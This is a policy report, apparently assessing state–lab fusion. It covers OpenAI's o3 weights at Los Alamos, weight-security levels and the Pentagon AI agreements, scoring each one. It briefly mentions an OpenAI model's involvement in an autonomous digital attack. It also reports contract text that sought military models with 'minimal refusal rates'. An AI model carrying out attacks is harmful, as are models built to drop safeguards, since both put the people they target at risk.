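If Anthropic's only classified work were through Palantir's platform, joint command would probably score 0, because Anthropic supplied a model and other people operated it. But Anthropic also has staff doing classified work, including, by 2026, engineers inside the National Security Agency, according to the Cairo Review essay. If an intelligence officer gives these staff orders during an operation, that work scores 2, regardless of the terms of the Palantir contract.

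## OpenAI's model weights at Los Alamos

The classified copies of Claude ran on systems that private contractors operated. In 2025, OpenAI put the weights of its reasoning model o3 on a supercomputer that the US government owns at Los Alamos National Laboratory. This looks like the clearest case so far of the state possessing a lab's most valuable asset. But possession does not necessarily give the state control, and far less is public about what the holders may do with the weights than about who has them.

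### From the agreement to the launch

OpenAI announced the deal on 30 January 2025 at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration. Its product chief was also due to demonstrate features the public had not yet seen. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, OpenAI had never given US officials such a preview before.

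OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a plan for OpenAI and Microsoft to install o1, or another o-series model, on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. OpenAI also agreed to support nuclear security work, with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

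OpenAI and the laboratory had already studied together whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, and staff across the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes. The new work was more secret. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said on the day of the announcement that Venado would move to a classified network. The machine had opened in April 2024, and in its first months researchers used it for open science, such as research on materials and DNA.

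In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held o3's weights. Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Delivering the weights by hand made sense because Los Alamos keeps its supercomputers off the public internet, where nobody could download the file to them. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), a policy research organization, and a few disks can hold that much.

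It is unclear exactly when Venado changed networks. Vox dates the move to August, after scientists had used o3 for general research. But in mid-May, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) already described the move as under way. On 28 August, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running, it said only that the move had happened "earlier this year". The laboratory is probably the better source, though the move may have taken all summer.

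OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks before that announcement, so o3 was no longer its best model. The laboratory planned to use o3 to study how plutonium ages and to guard against biological threats, among other things. Scientists type questions to it from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses a chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

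The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so the laboratory relies partly on simulations and the records of more than 1,000 past tests to judge whether old warheads still work. Its researchers hope AI can help them learn more from those records, and perhaps suggest an explosive that is less likely to go off if dropped.

### Who holds which powers over the weights

Custody of a model consists of several powers that two parties can split. OpenAI still has its original copy of o3 and can do as it likes with it, so the table covers only the copy on Venado. Several answers are unknown because OpenAI and the laboratory have not published their contract.

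| Power | What it means | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Keeping the file on one's own hardware | Los Alamos |
| Running | Putting questions to the model | Los Alamos day to day. How far OpenAI can restrict the uses is not public |
| Copying | Putting the weights on a second machine | Not public |
| Retraining | Adjusting the weights with new data | Not public |
| Inspection | Studying the weights themselves, for example to look for hidden flaws | Not public |
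| Updating | Replacing the model with a newer one | Both: OpenAI has the newer model and Los Alamos controls the machine |
| Deletion | Destroying the copy | Los Alamos in practice. Whether OpenAI can demand it is not public |

Los Alamos may hold the weights without being able to copy them. If OpenAI handed over an ordinary file, a Venado administrator could probably copy it in an afternoon, even if the contract prohibited it. But a company can also deliver encrypted weights that only approved chips can unlock, and can let the key expire. RAND recommends a technique of this kind, called confidential computing, but judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for everyday use. Neither side has said which kind of file was in the briefcases.

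The "selective review" of uses is just as vague. OpenAI did not say who reviews them, or what happens if a reviewer objects to a weapons project the laboratory wants. A veto would give OpenAI some influence over classified work, but it would be hard to enforce on a network the company cannot monitor.

Whether the laboratory has retrained o3 could matter most. Vox describes the old test records as "training data" for AI, which could mean that the laboratory has retrained o3 on them, but could equally mean that it trains separate models of its own or lets o3 look up the records. If it did retrain o3, anyone who questioned the new version cleverly enough might be able to extract bomb data. Officials would then probably treat the new weights as restricted data, which is secret no matter who produced it. OpenAI could be barred from taking that version of its own model back to its offices or showing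 it to most of its engineers. The loss would be small because OpenAI would still have the original, but the same rule applied to a lab's main model would be ruinous.

OpenAI's strongest power is over updates. Los Alamos may be able to keep o3 running indefinitely, but it cannot upgrade it to GPT-5 on its own. Staff who have come to depend on the model will want the next one, which only OpenAI can supply.

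### Government machine, company cloud or open weights

Suppliers usually keep a model's weights and sell access to it. Sandia, one of the three laboratories that share Venado, buys access this way for less secret work. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate instance of ChatGPT that the laboratory set up in its own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia controls who uses the tool but does not have the weights on its own machines. A supplier that serves a model from the cloud can replace it overnight or stop serving it, subject to the contract.

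Meta's Llama models are at the other extreme. An agency can download the weights, put them on as many machines as it wants, retrain them, examine their internals and delete them, without any contact with Meta beyond accepting a standard license. Meta cannot recall a copy and may not know that it exists. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. OpenAI also released the weights of two smaller models in August 2025, the same month Los Alamos announced that o3 was running.

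An agency that runs Llama therefore has more custody of the model than Los Alamos is known to have over o3, even if the agency has no relationship with Meta. The Venado deal involved a negotiated agreement, a guarded delivery and advisers with security clearances. Possession is a poor measure of fusion because it would make Meta the lab closest to the state, and just as close to the hobbyists and foreign armies that have downloaded Llama.

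An agency that holds a model's weights can probably keep using the model after its maker objects. If OpenAI disliked what Los Alamos was doing with o3, it could not switch the model off remotely, as a cloud supplier could. But possession of the weights does not show who decides what OpenAI builds, sells or researches.

### The security argument for shared custody

Some security researchers think that labs and the government will have to share the job of guarding model weights, whether or not either side wants closer ties. They start from a scale that RAND drew up after interviewing experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

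| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins and access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, and two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
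| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection on a par with top-secret intelligence, and eight layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Some of the experts thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

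*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a firmer case for government help. It estimates that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support, because companies cannot run their own counterintelligence service or designate sites with classified protection. Companies also have too little reason to pay for SL5, since much of the benefit of keeping a model from a foreign army goes to the public. The paper calls the Energy Department and its laboratories "natural starting points" for secure computing partnerships because they already guard nuclear secrets and materials.

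Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments. They disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. That is a reason for caution about the details, but it doesn't affect whether the basic economic argument is sound.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, leaves more room for the labs to manage alone. It borrows heavily from the rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The weights sit on a separate network, and large transfers go on encrypted disks, much as OpenAI carried o3 to Los Alamos by hand. But the company's own security chief, or a site manager, approves each site, and the company does its own vetting in place of government clearances. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough. The task force behind it hopes to make SL5 possible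 by 2028 or 2029, sooner than the five-year minimum in the Gekker paper.

The security argument makes a convincing case for state help, but a much weaker one for state custody of the weights. Officials can warn a lab about spies, vet its staff and test its defenses with mock attacks without holding its weights. The state would gain custody if the lab moved its main model to a site where officials controlled the doors and the computer accounts. The lab would then need the state's permission to work on its own product, which is a 2 on the scale, even if everyone involved had thought of the move as a security measure.

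OpenAI kept its original weights and put a copy at Los Alamos, so the deal did nothing to protect the original. RAND's list of ways that weights get stolen includes extra copies that are less secure than the rest. The copy on Venado is probably better guarded than those that served ChatGPT's users, so it's unlikely to have been the weak point.

### The objection that closer ties create more targets

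The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raises the opposite worry in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, which argues that bringing AI companies into the national laboratories "widens the surface for cyber attacks". Classified weapons systems run on isolated networks, but much of the research around them does not. If companies, universities and laboratories share data and cloud accounts, a hacker can break in through the partner with the worst security rather than through the laboratory itself. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group with ties to China, has already used stolen cloud credentials to reach valuable data elsewhere.

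If Chinese hackers broke into a shared system to copy an AI company's training methods, American officials might mistake them for spies targeting the nuclear arsenal and respond far more harshly than they would to commercial spying. CSIS notes that this risk might deter some attackers, because they cannot be sure how Washington would react. Relying on that deterrent would be dangerous, since the attackers may not realize how close they are to nuclear work.

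The objection applies only weakly to the Venado deal. OpenAI brought the model to the laboratory on disks, and the laboratory's data stayed on a closed network. CSIS says such networks are not immune to attack, but the deal created no known online connection between OpenAI and the weapons designers. The OpenAI researchers with security clearances may be more exposed than the network, because a foreign intelligence service now has another reason to recruit them.

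The objection is much stronger against the American Science Cloud, a government plan to make laboratory data available to industry and universities. CSIS recommends that the cloud have strict identity checks and that the most sensitive data stay inside the laboratories, but it does not want the partnerships to stop.

### What has happened since o3

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes it as a framework for sharing information and exploring projects, with separate agreements to follow for any that go ahead. The memorandum is meant to support the Genesis Mission, a program President Trump ordered in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. OpenAI also described an earlier event where more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried AI models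 and gave feedback for future systems, as customers of software companies often do.

The White House compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. OpenAI's part, as far as it is public, resembles it only slightly, because the company's memorandum leaves every project to a later agreement and gives the government no power over the company. The program is growing. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reported in July that the two laboratories would lead 13 projects in a $5 billion effort, including work on nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The program also covers weapons work, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

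Los Alamos also plans two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less secret science, partly because Venado's move to the classified network cut off some of the open research that had used it. In January 2026 the laboratory expected both that summer. In mid-July, NNSA (2026) still described both as planned, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise building them and Nvidia supplying the chips. It is not public whether either will run an OpenAI model.

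It is also not public whether Venado has received anything newer than o3. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August that agencies using the cloud could get OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, a service with federal security approval. This came only weeks after one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. If nobody has carried newer weights to Los Alamos, its weapons scientists may have a much worse model than officials doing unclassified office work.

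### Scores for the Los Alamos arrangement

The scores below are for December 2025 and cover only OpenAI's work with the national laboratories. Its agreement with the Pentagon has different terms.

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 0 | OpenAI built o3 for general sale, and the December memorandum leaves joint projects to separate agreements |
| Custody of model weights | 1 | Laboratory staff run a copy on a closed government network |
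| Exclusivity | 0 | The public could use o3 in April 2025, before Los Alamos received it |
| Security clearances | 0 | Only the researchers who advise on classified work are known to need them, which is usual in contracting |
| State equity | 0 | There is no known US government stake |
| Joint command | 0 | Laboratory staff operate the model, and OpenAI describes its researchers' role as consultation |

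Custody scores 1, as it did for Claude, but on different evidence. Anthropic swore in court that it could not shut down its classified copies, although private contractors held them. The government itself holds OpenAI's copy, but OpenAI has made no such statement about it. If o3 turned out to need a key that OpenAI had to renew, the score would fall to 0. The score would stay at 1 if proof emerged that Los Alamos had copied or retrained the model, because OpenAI would still control its original.

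The research score is the most certain. Los Alamos scored 2 on that criterion because officials set its main goals, but in this deal it was a customer for something a private company had already made. Aric Hagberg, who leads its computational sciences division, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

The joint command score is the least certain because it relies on OpenAI's own description of what its cleared researchers do. It would rise to 2 if the laboratory's weapons managers were giving those researchers orders. OpenAI's right to review uses could show how independent it is, but there is no public case of OpenAI rejecting a use.

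## The four Pentagon prototype agreements of July 2025

The public knows more about the agreements Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI made with the Pentagon in summer 2025 than about OpenAI's contract with Los Alamos. The Intercept, a news site, sued for the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, and reported on the released text in September 2026. The agreements involve the labs in military planning more deeply than the 2025 announcements suggested. But most of the clauses concern a lab's work for the Pentagon, and few could affect what it builds for everyone else.

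### Contracts outside the procurement rules

All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements. The name dates from 1958, when Congress allowed the new agency NASA to enter into contracts, leases and "other transactions". The trade publication Calibre Defence describes the Pentagon's version as a flexible but legally binding way to fund new technology without all the rules for traditional contracts.

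An ordinary weapons contract often brings federal cost accounting standards and standard patent clauses, in addition to the rules on costs and cancellation that bind Lockheed Martin. Under other transaction agreements, the two sides negotiate most of these terms themselves. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a database entry on Anthropic's agreement, lists the agreement as exempt from the cost accounting standards. The legal definition of a prototype is also broad enough to include a new military use of a commercial product. If the Pentagon held a competition for the first agreement and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company a production contract without a second competition.

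The Pentagon uses these lighter rules to attract companies that don't want government auditors in their accounts, so using this type of agreement is not in itself a sign of fusion. It does make the deals harder to judge from outside. Most clauses in a standard contract come from published regulations, so outsiders can guess much of what a secret contract contains, but an other transaction agreement has no such default text. The journalist Jack Poulson has complained about the "crumbling public transparency" of these agreements.

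### The sums and the labs' revenue

The Pentagon gave OpenAI its agreement in June 2025 and the other three labs theirs on 14 July. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies to Address National Security* (2025) gives each award a ceiling of $200 million. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each of the three July agreements, or 1% of the ceiling. The same notice lists a $58.5 million contract for Lockheed Martin to maintain and modernize equipment, with $5.8 million committed immediately.

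The notice lists the third AI company as AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco, and does not mention xAI, which presumably does government work through AIQ Phase. The notice gives July 2026 as the expected completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and the database entry gives an end date in July 2027.

By the end of March 2026, the possible value of OpenAI's agreement had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, and its end date had been extended by a year to June 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. OpenAI had by then agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. One extra dollar could not cover that work, so the money probably goes through other contracts or does not appear in public records. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform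 training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than the Pentagon is publicly known to have committed under the better-known prototype agreement.

Even the full ceiling would be small for most of the labs. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on each lab evenly over two years, each would receive $100 million a year. Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year by August 2025, so the agreement could have brought in about 2% of that. At that rate, Anthropic was earning the $2 million first committed to it roughly every three and a half hours. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since grown several times larger.

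The exception may be xAI, whose 2025 revenue was probably only a few hundred million dollars, so an extra $100 million a year would have mattered to it. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has large contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. Officials who wanted something from xAI could therefore put pressure on SpaceX's much bigger business, even if the AI agreement itself paid very little. For the other three labs, the prospect of larger military contracts later was probably a better reason to sign than the money on offer.

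### What the labs agreed to do

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit, has posted the documents on its website. The labs agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to combat. The table sorts the main clauses by whose work they could influence.

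| Clause | What happens under it | Could it steer the lab's general research? |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | The lab builds tools for military tasks | No, only its work for the Pentagon |
| Briefings by the Pentagon | Officials may tell the lab about missions, threats and plans, and share test data | Possibly, because the lab may use them in deciding what to develop and release |
| Briefings by the lab | The lab describes how its models perform, how people may use future ones and where it expects the technology to go | No, though officials learn what is coming |
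| Tabletop exercises | Lab engineers and policy experts play through realistic scenarios with the military | No |
| Risk forecasting | The lab predicts dangers from its next models | Only if it changes a model because of what it finds |
| "Iterative refinement" | The lab improves models for military problems over repeated rounds | Only if it refines the model that everyone uses |

The Pentagon's briefings could influence a lab's own decisions the most. Their stated purpose includes "to inform development / release of technologies". For example, if officers told a lab that they often lose their satellite links, the lab might decide to build a smaller model that runs on a laptop and sell it to everyone. The military would have influenced the lab's research, but a bank with the same problem could have done so too. The Pentagon has long briefed weapons makers on its future needs, partly to help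 them decide where to spend their own research money.

The word "release" is more unusual. Officials might warn a lab that a hostile army could exploit a model it was about to publish, and the lab might then hold the model back. The released text doesn't let officials demand this. If such warnings became routine and labs usually followed them, the Pentagon would have the standing voice that scores a 1 on research. No example of this is public so far.

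The labs also brief the Pentagon on future models. Companies often show big customers their plans, and the agreements give the Pentagon no power over the labs' plans. But the information could be useful to a government that later wanted such power. In the Cairo Review essay's account of how state control grows, the first stage is monitoring through reports and tests.

The refinement clause covers "areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" but does not specify which models the labs will refine. Anthropic described its part as "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data", which means training a finished model further on military examples. This produces a separate version and leaves the original unchanged. The labs may still learn things from the military version that help them improve their general models, as they do from other demanding customers. The clause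 would be a sign of fusion only if the Pentagon could decide which of those lessons the labs applied to their general models.

Some of the prototypes have gone into serious use. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon analyzed images and other intelligence with technology Anthropic supplied under its agreement, separately from Anthropic's work with Palantir.

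Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies the military use of data and AI, told The Intercept that the contracts show engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. That is a fair description, but Lockheed Martin's engineers also work closely with the Air Force. Goodfriend's better point is about the labs' public promises. The labs agreed in July 2025 to refine models for "autonomous systems", and Anthropic and OpenAI later presented autonomous weapons as a firm limit. The two positions can be consistent, since a drone that carries supplies is also an autonomous system. But the limit allows more of this kind of work than many readers of those promises probably assumed.

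### The labs' influence on the Pentagon

Several clauses give the labs a say in military policy. All four labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI. Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI and to hold seminars on responsible use. The contracts cite the labs' "clear vision of the next wave" of the technology as the reason for having them forecast risks.

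Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Khlaaf objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products, and adds that the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence and have favored risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. Independent assessments would serve the public better.

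The objection is partly right. A lab that expects to sell its next model to the Pentagon has a reason to describe dangers that only a newer model can fix. But outsiders can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and the labs know the most about what they are building. The Pentagon therefore needs the labs' forecasts and someone else to check them. The released text doesn't prohibit it from hiring an independent assessor.

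The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, makes the same complaint about military AI in general. It found that industry leaders are taking on "a greater policymaking role" in buying, testing and overseeing products in which they have a financial stake. The scale for fusion measures only what the state decides for the lab, so a lab could score 0 on all six criteria and still write much of the strategy under which the Pentagon buys its models.

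### OpenAI on classified networks

In early 2026, the Pentagon asked the labs to extend the agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without explicit bans on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI signed an amendment on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

The amendment replaced OpenAI's general power to set the rules for military use with a list of specific limits. In 2025 the Pentagon had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies and safety guidelines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", with some exceptions. Most suppliers have even less say over how the military uses their products, so the change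 made the deal more like ordinary contracting.

OpenAI describes three red lines for its work with the Pentagon: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract language is looser. It forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, and its main directive on such weapons requires testing and high-level review but does not ban them. The contract sentence by itself therefore adds little to existing restrictions. The Intercept similarly concluded that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal.

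OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not weaken the limits. This is convincing for the weapons directive, which the contract cites by its January 2023 date. But the published language gives no date for "Department policy", so if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, its lawyers could argue that the contract's limits had loosened too.

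On 2 March, after the deal was signed, OpenAI announced stronger limits on surveillance. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban includes tracking people with commercially acquired data, such as phone location records, which officials can buy without a warrant. The word "intentionally" leaves it somewhat unclear how the ban applies to Americans whose messages turn up in foreign intelligence. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Altman's comment that the agencies would first need "a follow-on modification", so the two sides can remove that limit by agreeing to change it.

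OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the model. It provides access only through the cloud, runs its own filters and classifiers there, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It says this lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the red lines, and that it can end the contract if not. If that account is accurate, OpenAI has kept the kind of control that Anthropic said under oath it did not have over Claude on classified networks. But the evidence for OpenAI's account is a blog post it wrote to defend an unpopular deal.

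OpenAI also argues that the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data center could still pick targets for drones that stay connected. OpenAI's models are already part of a separate Pentagon project to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, where they will turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. A person gives the commands, and OpenAI says the project follows its policies.

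Less is known about Google's terms for classified work. Rappler carried a news report, which Reuters could not verify, that quotes Google's amendment as giving the company no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Such a clause would be normal, since Lockheed Martin also has no veto over where the Air Force flies its aircraft, though it can decide whether to sell more of them.

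Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract." In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), she suggests that contracts may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons. The four agreements illustrate the problem, because the limits on military AI depend on which lab's model an officer uses, and the public can read only some of those limits.

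### Engineers at combatant commands

Under the February amendment, OpenAI also places forward-deployed engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its models. They may go to "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. One of these, Central Command, covers the Middle East. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude during the 2026 bombing of Iran for work that included identifying targets.

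Contractors have long worked near the front, where they routinely keep aircraft and radars running. A technician who fixes an aircraft engine has no influence on what the pilot attacks, but an engineer who adjusts a model at Central Command might change which targets it ranks highest. If an officer asked for such a change during an operation, the engineer could make it or call a manager at OpenAI first. That choice would show whether the military or OpenAI was really in command, which the released text does not settle.

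The type of agreement makes this harder to guess. The rule that generally keeps agencies from supervising Lockheed Martin's staff does not automatically apply to an other transaction agreement. The amendment may include a similar rule, possibly in a section called "System Oversight", but the Pentagon redacted that section completely, and it could just as easily concern software audits. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but that shows little because The Intercept was still waiting in September 2026 for those labs' agreements on classified networks.

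OpenAI's blog post says safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop", which suggests the engineers can consult them about doubtful requests. It is not publicly known whether the researchers can stop anything.

### The "minimal refusal rates" text

One of the released documents, version P00003 of the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI, lists custom models among the things OpenAI had to deliver. The models are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The text does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

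OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny ever agreeing to this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the document made the denials less convincing. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that both sides signed an expanded version of P00003 on 6 February. When The Intercept asked whether it had the final text, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it did. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Several days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised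 the correct one, but gave no date.

The denials are probably true. Both organizations made them on the record during a lawsuit that could force the release of the real text, and government offices do send out the wrong file. Some doubt remains because the Pentagon's denial covers only "active" contracts. The amendment for classified networks also has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", and the Pentagon redacted all of that section's text.

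Any model for military use has to refuse less than the public version, as Claude Gov does. The ordinary ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes, and a model that did the same for a targeting officer would be useless. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. OpenAI says it does not provide models to the Pentagon with the "guardrails off". Both could be right if the draft asked for much more than the final contract allows.

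Either way, the text is poor evidence of fusion. The "Mission Models" were a special product for one customer, and the public's ChatGPT would have stayed the same. If OpenAI's account is correct, the episode is evidence of independence, because OpenAI refused a Pentagon request and the Pentagon still gave it a bigger role three weeks after signing the revised version.

### From four suppliers to eight

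On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The first press release listed seven companies, and Oracle joined the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The final list in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover secret networks and those at the next level up, for top-secret and other highly sensitive data.

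Only some of these companies are frontier labs. Nvidia mainly designs chips, Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply cloud computing. It was unclear in May whether all eight already had permission to run on the networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Still, the list is strong evidence that no lab has an exclusive deal. The Pentagon said one of its goals was to avoid depending on any one supplier, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, called such dependence "irresponsible".

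The labs are also free to sell to other customers. The four had to compete for individual orders from the start, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). xAI announced products for any federal agency on the day of its award. OpenAI has since offered ChatGPT to civilian agencies with no license fee and half-price usage, and extended the offer to state and local governments.

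There is also no sign that the military gets the best products first. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's site for unclassified work, had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026. It offered only Gemini until 31 August, when officials added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The public had been using both for years. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and says it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let this official build AI agents or connect the models to an email inbox.

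But having many suppliers gives the Pentagon more bargaining power than it had when Anthropic was the only lab on its classified networks. Michael said that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. A lab that refuses a request now knows that several others could take over within months. Low exclusivity is therefore good evidence that the state has not claimed a lab for itself, but little evidence that the lab can resist pressure.

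### What the redactions could hide

The Pentagon blacked out parts of the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Some of the redacted text probably concerns prices and technical methods, which companies routinely keep from competitors. The more important gaps are in the lists of what the labs must deliver, which grew as the work progressed. The Pentagon redacted the descriptions of the added items.

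A list of deliverables would probably not include a clause letting officials stop a lab's training runs, but it could easily include early access to a new model, computing power reserved for the military, or a copy of a model's weights. Early access or reserved computing power would raise the exclusivity score to 1 if it made civilian customers wait, and a copy of the weights could raise the custody score to 1. The slow arrival of new products on GenAI.mil is some evidence against early access, though the Pentagon could be testing unreleased models elsewhere.

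The published limits on use have a similar weakness, because OpenAI chose which passages to quote and another clause could qualify them. The Brennan Center complains that even basic facts about the AI systems the Pentagon adopts are hard to find. But the unpublished text matters less where the labs' conduct is known. Anthropic refused to sign an amendment, and OpenAI apparently had a clause removed. Both disputes were over models for the Pentagon's own use, where a customer's wishes should count most. It would be strange if officials who had to bargain over those models could secretly dictate what the labs built for the public.

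### Scores for the prototype agreements

The first column of scores covers the agreements with all four labs as they stood in July 2025. The second covers OpenAI's agreement as of September 2026, including the amendment for classified networks. Neither includes the labs' other government work.

| Criterion | All four labs, July 2025 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 0 | 0 | Officials can brief the labs and order adapted models, and the labs decide what else to build |
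| Custody of model weights | Unknown | 0 | The published terms of 2025 don't settle who holds the adapted models; OpenAI now delivers only through the cloud and runs its own safeguards |
| Exclusivity | 0 | 0 | The Pentagon uses several suppliers, and the labs sell to everyone |
| Security clearances | 0 | 0 | Only staff on classified work are known to need them |
| State equity | 0 | 0 | No published term gives the government shares |
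| Joint command | 0 | Unknown | The 2025 text describes briefings, exercises and joint engineering; nobody has published who directs OpenAI's engineers at military commands |

The research score is 0, though it was the hardest to decide. Weapons makers receive similar briefings on missions and threats, and there is no known case of a lab changing its general plans after one. Still, the briefings come close to giving officials a standing voice, and someone who gave more weight to the word "release" could reasonably score it 1. Minutes showing that officials regularly discussed a lab's release dates would be enough to raise the score.

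OpenAI's custody score is based on the company's own description of the deal. The score would rise to 1 if the Pentagon or its cloud suppliers could keep the model running after OpenAI withdrew it, as seems to have been possible with Claude.

The joint command score could be anything from 0 to 2, depending on whether OpenAI or the local commander decides what the engineers do during an operation.

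## Technology executives commissioned into the Army Reserve

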